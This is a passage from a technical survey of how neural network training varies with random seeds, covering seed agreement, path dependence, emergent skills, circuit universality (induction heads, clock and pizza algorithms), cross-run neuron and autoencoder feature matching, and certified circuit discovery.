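where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. On two sets of science questions, $\kappa$ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is when two models pick at random among four options, this means the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two models can therefore have the same score and disagree on more than a third of the test. These models are small and get many questions wrong, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

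The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and they were the only runs in which the loss spiked during training. To see when they went wrong, the researchers fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five states using simple measures of the weights, such as their overall size and variation. The weights of the two outliers began to deviate long before their scores dropped. Both runs left one state early and later fell back to a previous one, while the stable runs passed through the states in order.

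The states did not work as an early warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy from them reliably. Two of the ten largest models were outliers and none of the forty smaller ones were, but ten runs are too few to say how common such failures are at that size.

### Four phases of agreement

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow the models' predictions through training. They measured the KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities at 4,662 positions in text held out from training, and found that it changed in four phases.

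| Training steps | What the models predict | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost the same probability for every token | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, mostly regardless of context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Probabilities that begin to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 to the end | Probabilities that depend on more and more of the context | Rises slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

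The loss kept falling even while the models were diverging. Suppose the next token after some phrase is "yes" half the time, and two models both give it a probability of 10%. Each has an expected loss of 1.20. Later, one model gives "yes" 30% and the other gives it 70%. Each now has an expected loss of 0.78, so both have improved even though their predictions no longer match.

By the end of training, models agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they agreed less than before training began.

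Fehlauer and colleagues didn't test why larger models reconverge faster. One plausible reason is that the pretraining objective, cross-entropy, has a single minimum, where predictions match the true frequencies. Larger models get closer to this minimum, and predictions that are all close to the true frequencies must be close to each other. Another possible reason involves induction heads, which do the copying task described earlier. The last phase starts at about the time these heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that they may stabilise training. But the optimiser's step size also peaks at about step 2,000, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the heads or the step size matters.

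Disagreement between seeds shrinks slowly as models get larger. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that in several families of models it shrinks as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $\gamma$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model with ten times as many weights therefore has 17% to 37% less disagreement. If the trend continued from a billion weights to a trillion, 25% to 58% of the disagreement would remain. Errors that all the seeds share shrink faster, so a growing share of larger models' remaining error depends on the seed.

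### Small changes early in training

Summers and Dinneen found that changing one starting weight by the smallest possible amount is enough to produce a different final model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how the effect depends on when the change happens. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly altered the copy's weights. They then trained both to the end on the same batches in the same order, with hardware randomness removed, so the alteration was the only difference between them.

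The distance between the two final sets of weights is a poor measure of how different the models are, because very different weights can work equally well. A better test is to move in a straight line from one set of weights, $\theta_A$, to the other, $\theta_B$, and watch the loss on the way. The *loss barrier* is

$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

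At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, for example, every weight is the average of the two models' values, and the formula compares the blend's loss with the average of the two models' losses. If no blend has a higher loss than the corresponding average, the barrier is zero, and researchers treat the two models as lying in the same low-loss region, or *basin*. A large barrier means that some blends of the two models perform badly.

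The test can mislead, as a network with two weights shows. Let the network compute $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both have zero loss, and their midpoint, (1.5, 0.75), has a loss of only 0.016. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also have zero loss, but their midpoint is (0, 0), where the loss is 1. A large barrier separates this second pair even though both compute the same function. So a barrier shows that two models lie in different basins, but it doesn't prove that they behave differently.

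In larger networks, this ambiguity arises mainly because the units in a layer can swap places without changing the function. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the copy's units to match the original as closely as possible, but this did not lower the barriers. The models' internal activations also differed more when the barriers were higher. The two models therefore probably learned different functions, although the algorithm may have missed a better reordering.

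At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to cause a barrier, meaning that loss rose at points between the two trained networks' weights. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the original random weights to cause a barrier. In an ordinary run, hardware rounding alone can cause a tiny early change, so even runs with the same seed can produce different networks.

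Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. When models share the first part of training and then branch off with different data orders, they disagree less the later they branch. Chang and colleagues' results fit this too, since models that shared all of pretraining had much more similar non-refusal rates than models that shared none.

Pretrained networks are far more stable than randomly initialised ones, but longer pretraining doesn't always make them more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers between fine-tuning runs. OLMo, a more recent language model, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on maths problems. They suspect that a model can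 fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that post-training will have a predictable result just because it starts from a thoroughly trained base model.

### Skills that a run either learns or doesn't

For some skills, runs with different seeds split into those that succeed and those that fail. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned a method that also works on longer numbers and one of runs that hadn't.

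This can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and unsuccessful ones 0%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises evenly from 9% to 81%. But most studies train only one model per size. Such a study might get scores of 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%, which would make the skill seem to appear suddenly at the third size. With these probabilities, the five scores have a 57% chance of showing a single clean jump somewhere.

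Zhao and colleagues' addition models behaved much like this. The most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually. There was a real threshold, since no model succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when the researchers varied the width instead, fewer than two attention heads per layer. But most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger than these minimums.

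The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain the split, at least for this task. The check was a response to sceptics, who have argued that such scoring makes smooth improvement look like a sudden jump in ability. For example, a model that gets 39 of 40 digits right scores zero if the test requires an exact answer.

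Pretraining a large model 80 times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training it with 80 different seeds. The data mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the models fell into two clusters. One scored close to zero because its models didn't answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, which is what random guessing would achieve. The clusters therefore differed mostly in whether the models had learned to answer with a letter, rather than in what they knew. A model three times the size learned the format with every seed on the same data.

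In a third experiment, larger models varied more from seed to seed than smaller ones. The models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?". The training examples fit two rules, one that moves the main verb's auxiliary and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark", where only moving the main verb's auxiliary gives correct English. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on such sentences and followed neither rule consistently. The six-layer models were each more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they always moved the first auxiliary.

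### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked inside the fifty PolyPythias runs for the cause of such jumps. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that repeated an earlier one. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, while at smaller sizes some never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each run they examined, the probability of the right token stayed close to zero for a long time, then shot up between one checkpoint and the next.

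At the same moment, some attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following a clear pattern. In the repetition task, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy. To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention shares (the $\alpha_{ij}$ in the attention formula) from the checkpoint after the jump and put them into the checkpoint before it, changing nothing else. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the network was nearly ready before the jump, and the model mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The researchers chose the 16 heads because they had the largest effect on that one prompt, so the result shows that the patterns were enough to produce the skill, but not that the skill requires these particular heads.

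Tiny differences between runs can become all-or-nothing ones partly because some skills need two attention heads to work together. In copying, a head that looks at the previous token is of little use until another head uses its output, so the optimiser may get hardly any signal from half of the mechanism. Which run finds both halves first is then largely a matter of luck. On artificial tasks where the right attention pattern was known in advance, nudging attention towards it almost eliminated the long wait before models learned the task. Adding more heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. If so, larger models learn such skills earlier simply because they have more chances, which might also partly explain why their predictions reconverge faster.

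Whether a skill counts as recurrent or run-dependent can depend on when in training it is measured. In the models with 410 million weights, the ability to continue a repeated sequence was run-dependent partway through training, when only some runs had acquired it, but recurrent by the end. All the language models in this study have fewer than a billion weights and the tasks are elementary, so more sophisticated abilities may not arise in the same way.

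### The case that the variance is harmless

Two runs can get different test scores without either model being better. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. On a test set of 10,000 images, the best and worst scores differed by 1.4 percentage points, a gap that researchers in the field might well treat as progress. Jordan then split the test set in half. If some seeds produced better models, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

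The runs' mistakes behaved like independent coin flips. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were independent, 22.0% of runs should have got both right, and 21.8% did. Across thousands of images, this randomness will make some runs score higher than others even if none is better. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.149 on the actual test set.

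Once a model has trained for long enough, there is little reason to retrain it with another seed in the hope of better average accuracy on familiar kinds of input. After only 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the true accuracies varied more, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. But even two classifiers with the same accuracy get different images wrong, which matters for safety because a developer often cares about particular answers, such as the response to one dangerous request.

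Changing the seed can matter more on unfamiliar inputs, and users and attackers don't restrict themselves to familiar ones. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the estimated standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers also varied more on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones. In language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found more disagreement between seeds on chess games, chemical notation and formal proofs than on web text. Even on familiar inputs, Jordan found large, genuine differences between seeds when fine-tuning the larger version of BERT, which is known to be unstable to train.

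In the best-known example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top varied. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

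McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that uses the shortcut of answering yes whenever two sentences share the same words will say that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model wasn't good at this, but some models had evidently adopted the shortcut completely and others hadn't. Scores on the ordinary test didn't show which models had adopted it. However, the runs were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of unusual sentence, so unfamiliar input can produce large differences between runs but doesn't always.

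In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) applied the interpolation test to the same models. They found large barriers between models that handled the swapped sentences well and models that handled them badly, but few barriers within either group. The models had settled into two basins. Those in the larger basin were sensitive to grammatical structure, though they had shortcuts of their own, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary sentences, so the geometry of the familiar task indicated how a model would behave on an unfamiliar one. It was a less reliable guide near the edge of a basin, where models behaved somewhat like those in the other basin.

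### What path dependence predicts

Suppose a developer trains 100 models and finds, halfway through, that 30 of them use a dangerous shortcut. If path dependence is high, most of those 30 will still use it at the end and most of the other 70 won't. What a model learns early shapes what it learns later, so a small difference at the start can determine which of several stable outcomes it reaches. If path dependence is low, all 100 models will end up much the same. Later training may replace the early mechanisms, and the developer can infer little about the finished models from the halfway result.

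High path dependence makes it more useful to check a model during training, because what the check finds is likely to last and correcting a fault early is more likely to have a permanent effect. A model is also easier to study before it becomes very capable. But two laboratories with almost the same training setup could end up with models that behave differently, so a safety result from one might not hold at the other. With low path dependence, the results would carry over, and researchers might be able to predict a model's behaviour from general principles, such as which solution is simplest, without following every step of its training. But they would have to wait until late in training to trust a direct test.

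The evidence so far suggests that path dependence varies between training setups. Juneja and colleagues' results suggest high path dependence. During fine-tuning to recognise paraphrases, models near the edge of the shortcut basin sometimes drifted out, but those near its centre became more firmly settled. An early check could therefore have identified many of the models that would end up with the shortcut. The larger language models in Baherwani and colleagues' study suggest low path dependence, since all of them eventually learned to continue a repeated sequence. An early check of those models would have been misleading, because a model tested shortly before its jump would have seemed unable to do something it could do a thousand steps later.

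Even when runs end up clearly different, an early check may not predict it. In PolyPythias, the researchers couldn't reliably predict the two outlier runs until training was more than 80% complete. Before relying on an early check, a developer needs evidence that the specific property it measures persists through the rest of training.

Path dependence also varies with the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of an image classifier's random starting weights. With plain gradient descent and small steps, every version fitted at least 99.5% of its training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for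 each weight, the gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points. A standard, well-tuned recipe with larger steps and weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, removed it.

This is compatible with Kwok and colleagues' finding that Adam and weight decay make training *more* sensitive to small changes, because a training recipe can bring every run to the same accuracy and still leave them in different basins. Das and colleagues compared average accuracy for different sizes of starting weight, whereas Kwok and colleagues looked at whether two nearly identical runs end in the same basin.

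## Whether separate runs learn the same circuits

Two runs can reach the same accuracy and still end in different basins, so equal scores don't show that two models work the same way inside. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks look for *features*, properties of the input that a network represents in its vectors, and *circuits*, parts of the network that carry out an identifiable step of its computation. These circuits are different from the Boolean circuits described earlier. Finding one can take a lot of manual work on a single model, and how useful that work is depends on whether the next run has the same circuit.

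The *universality hypothesis* says that different models learn similar features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms of it in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in every model trained in a similar way. Under weak universality, every model learns a solution from the same family, but which one it learns is somewhat arbitrary. If the strong form is true, circuits are recurrent properties, and researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them. If only the weak form is true, the family is recurrent but the choice within it is run-dependent, so researchers would know what to look for but would still have to examine each new model to find which solution it had learned.

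### Induction heads

The best evidence that the same circuits recur across runs is the pair of attention heads that does the copying task described earlier. Suppose the model has to predict the next token after "the cat sat because the".

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* at each position attends to the position just before it and adds what it finds to the vector. The vector at "cat" now also records that the token before it was "the".
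2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final "the" compares the current token with these records. It gives a high score to "cat", whose record matches.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position into the final vector, which raises the probability that "cat" comes next.

If the matching position scores 5 and the other four score 0, the softmax gives "cat" a share of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or 97%. The second head uses the first head's output, so it has to be in a later layer. The mechanism compares tokens rather than looking up known phrases, so it also works for a name that never occurred in training.

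*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists induction heads among the components that researchers have repeatedly found in language models. In the PolyPythias runs, all the models at the two largest sizes learned to copy, and Baherwani and colleagues traced the skill to induction heads. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so forming these heads lowers the loss in any run.

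### Four seeds of one small model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared whole models during training. They trained a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers and eight attention heads per layer four times, using different starting weights and data orders.

They first measured how each head affects the prediction of each token by perturbing the head's weights at random, favouring changes that did little harm overall, and recording how the loss on that token varied with the total loss. A head probably helps to predict a token if the changes that hurt the model overall also make that token less likely, and probably works against it if they make it more likely. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 numbers. A program called UMAP then plots the tokens as points in a plane, keeping tokens with similar lists close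 together where possible.

In the picture of the finished model, the tokens form a long, thin shape. A token's position along it depends mostly on how strongly the heads together promote or suppress that token. Tokens that complete a repeated phrase lie along one side and word endings along the other, and the two groups separate when the induction heads form. Spaces that follow other spaces stick out in a fin, ordered roughly by how many spaces came before them. Nobody had described this fin before, and it suggests that the model counts spaces.

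The models trained from all four seeds developed the body, the stripes and the fin, but a cluster of spacing tokens broke away from the main body partway through training in only two of them. The attention heads that do the copying also differed between seeds.

| Seed | Previous-token heads, first layer | Induction heads, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
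| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Heads in a layer, like other units, can swap places without changing the function the model computes, so their numbering is arbitrary. But seeds 1 and 4 have two induction heads while seeds 2 and 3 have one, and renumbering can't remove that difference.

Without the PolyPythias runs, I would call this moderate evidence for recurrence at most. Four runs without an exception rule out only failure rates above 53%, with 95% confidence. UMAP can also distort distances, and Wang and colleagues think the fin is probably prominent partly because the tokenizer produces many separate spaces.

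### One method, different representations

Copying may have only one solution that training finds easily. Chughtai and colleagues chose tasks with several known solutions. In the main one, a network receives two permutations (reorderings) of five objects, $a$ and $b$, and has to identify which of the 120 possible permutations is their combination, $ab$.

A representation assigns each permutation $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations, meaning $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, assigns each permutation a single number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices.

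According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores every candidate answer $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing, which means $c=ab$. In the standard representation the right answer scores 4 and the closest wrong answers score 2. The sign representation is much weaker, because it gives the same score to all 60 permutations with the right sign. A network can use several representations at once and add up the scores, since they all peak at the right answer.

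In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the rest didn't change the loss. They then trained the same network with 50 seeds. Most runs used two representations, typically these two, but some used more, and three others turned up less often. One representation, with six-by-six matrices, never appeared. Runs also learned representations in different orders. Simplicity doesn't fully explain which ones they learned, because the standard representation appeared more often than a close relative of the same size that would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

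Networks trained on six other groups also showed weak but not strong universality, since they all used the same method but learned different representations from seed to seed.

Even the weak form has been disputed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method. According to Stander and colleagues, the networks sort permutations into *cosets*, which are blocks of equal size, such as the 24 permutations that send the first object to the same place. This complicates counting how often a circuit recurs, because two careful teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed about what the circuit was.

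### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that fit the same data. Both place the numbers around a circle, with number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is the step between numbers (30° on a 12-hour dial).

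The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so it has to use the identity

$$\cos(wa+wb) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. These identities multiply one input by the other, which attention can do. Each candidate $c$ then gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock.

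The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

so it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is 0.26 from the centre on the line at 15°. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is on the same line, but 0.97 from the centre and on the opposite side. To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore the side. The approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ does both, and ReLU units can compute it because $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting score is

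$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

A pizza network's score for each possible answer is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers being added get further apart on the circle. When the numbers are directly opposite each other, the factor is zero and the network can't work out their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, the midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are both at the centre, though the sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles with different steps, so that pairs which are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut one pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

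Zhong and colleagues could change which algorithm networks learned by adjusting a setting that ranged from uniform attention, in which every position gets the same share, to ordinary learned attention. Networks learned the pizza algorithm at low settings and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the layers got wider. Most of this variation therefore comes from the recipe rather than the seed, although Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in the starting weights can also matter. Some networks seemed to mix the two.

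### Were there ever two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the supposed clock networks are pizza networks too. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, sorted the neurons (the units of the hidden layer) by the circle each one works with, and examined each group as a whole.

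Before its ReLU, a typical neuron in these networks computes $\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi')$, where training sets the shifts $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$. If the two shifts are equal, this expands to

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\varphi - (\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\varphi.$$

The bracketed terms are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. A whole group of such neurons therefore receives only the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ on that circle, which is where the pizza algorithm starts. The products that the clock algorithm needs don't appear. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons' shifts were mostly equal or nearly equal, and the pattern was almost the same with uniform attention as with learned attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

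This seems convincing for the first hidden layer, but it is less clear that it removes every difference between the networks. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale where 1 means no dependence. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do find some dependence on distance in clock networks, but the degree of dependence could still differ greatly between the two kinds of network even if the same description fits both.

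McCracken and colleagues give a still more general description that covers all these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several remainders together identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle plays the role of a remainder, but narrows down the answer only approximately. With a circle whose step is 1/59 of a turn, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.994. Adding a circle with a step of 17/59 widens the gap, making the totals 2 and 0.76. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of circles proportional to $\log n$ is enough for addition modulo $n$, even if their steps are random. This is weak universality again, at a more abstract level, because all the networks share the scheme but chance can decide which circles carry it out.

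Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which two networks can be alike. The networks can give the same outputs, carry out the same steps, hold the same information, or have individual components that do the same job. Much of the dispute about clocks and pizzas comes from comparing networks at different levels. The level that matters for safety depends on the tool. A monitor that reads one particular neuron works on both networks only if their components match, even if the networks share an abstract algorithm.

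### Neurons and directions across seeds

Individual neurons mostly don't match across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds and ran 100 million tokens through each. For every neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They subtracted the correlation they got from random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed in the medium-sized GPT-2, and 4.2% passed in the small version. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary.

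The few neurons that matched across runs were easier to understand than the rest. Some respond to a particular letter, or to a comma just before the current token. One lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Others make the model's prediction more or less certain, or effectively switch off an attention head. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons through the training of five models and found that more than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Deleting them raised the loss significantly. So a small share of neurons may recur across runs and be important, while most are particular to one run.

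Two models could also hold the same information in different coordinates. At every position, each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. If this vector is rotated and all the matrices that read from or write to it are adjusted to match, the model's behaviour stays essentially the same. The direction for "this text is in French" might be the first coordinate in one run and an equal mixture of the first two in another.

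In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine pretraining runs of Pythia-70m, a model with about 70 million weights. McCann used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Explained variance measures how well it rebuilds them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector. When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one run to the other runs, average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. Applying a rotation fitted to each pair of runs raised the average to between 0.85 and 0.99.

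The evidence supports a weaker claim than McCann's conclusion that separately trained models compute the same function up to a rotation. In a smaller model from the same study, the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 at rebuilding random noise with the same average and overall spread as the real vectors, so good rebuilding doesn't require shared features. A more demanding test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. The average correlation was close to zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. At best, about half of the features had a correlation above 0.5 after rotation. Rotation therefore explains a good part of the difference between runs but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

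A rotation of the residual stream also cannot explain why so few neurons match. The neurons read from the stream through a matrix, and adjusting that matrix to undo the rotation leaves their activity unchanged.

McCann also built three *steering vectors* on one run, representing positive sentiment, a name and the size of a number. Researchers add such vectors to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. When McCann added these three unchanged to other runs, they shifted the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. The test covers only three vectors and one small model, but it is a good reason to check a steering vector before using it on another run. The same caution applies to the directions that researchers use to switch refusal on or off.

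### Differences that come from the instrument

Some of the apparent variation between runs may come from the tools used to interpret the models rather than from the models themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the autoencoder's seed and kept the language model, the data and the data order the same.

Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries by pairing their entries to maximize total similarity. They did this once for the weights that detect each feature and once for the weights that write it back, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, and two with 131,000 entries shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. Across dictionaries trained with nine seeds on the Pythia model,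 about 35% of the entries in one dictionary still appeared in none of the others.

At least some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict quite well where the feature would be active. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could have missed this feature, depending on the random seed.

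An older type of autoencoder was more stable, and earlier studies that used it with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features shared. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's vectors rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. One possible reason is that some features, such as the circle of numbers in a modular-addition network, aren't single directions. A dictionary can cut a circle into arcs from any starting point, and all starting points are equally correct.

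Comparing features between two pretraining runs therefore requires a baseline, which is the overlap between two dictionaries from the same run. If dictionaries from the same run share only 42% of their features and dictionaries from different runs share 35%, the dictionary method accounts for most of the mismatch between runs.

Automated methods for finding circuits have a similar weakness. A researcher collects examples of some behaviour, and an algorithm scores every component by its effect on those examples and keeps the highest scorers. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit found in the same model.

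Anani and colleagues make the result provably stable against small changes to the examples. Their method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if the algorithm selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the repetitions, after allowing for sampling error. The method leaves out components that the algorithm neither selects nor rejects consistently.

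The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ of the examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of the changed examples, and then the algorithm gets the same input as before. The change can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. The component keeps its majority if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, which gives

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

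With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the settings for the image models, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one changed example. To cover five at the same $\tau$, the method would have to delete about 89% of the examples each time, which works only with a large collection. With enough examples, Anani and colleagues extended the guarantee to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On three language tasks with GPT-2 Small, they had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary method's circuits and were just as accurate. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 83% to 95% with about half as many components. The omitted components often responded to things that merely tend to appear alongside the object, such as the wrist under a digital watch.

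This fixes only the instability that comes from the choice of examples, and only within the stated number of changes. Paraphrasing every prompt in a set of 100 counts as 100 changes. An algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit every time would also pass, so the certificate doesn't show that a circuit is correct. The certificate applies to one trained model and one discovery algorithm, and another pretraining run could have a different circuit that is just as stable. Researchers could certify a circuit in each of several runs and compare them, which would make any difference between runs more credible, but they would first have to match the heads in one model to those in another.

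### Recurrent or guaranteed

Even if a circuit appeared in every run, the architecture would not guarantee it, because a network whose weights are all zero has no circuits. It is more useful to ask whether every model that performs the task must contain the circuit. No number of training runs can prove that it must, but a single set of weights or training data with which the same architecture performs the task without the circuit would disprove it.

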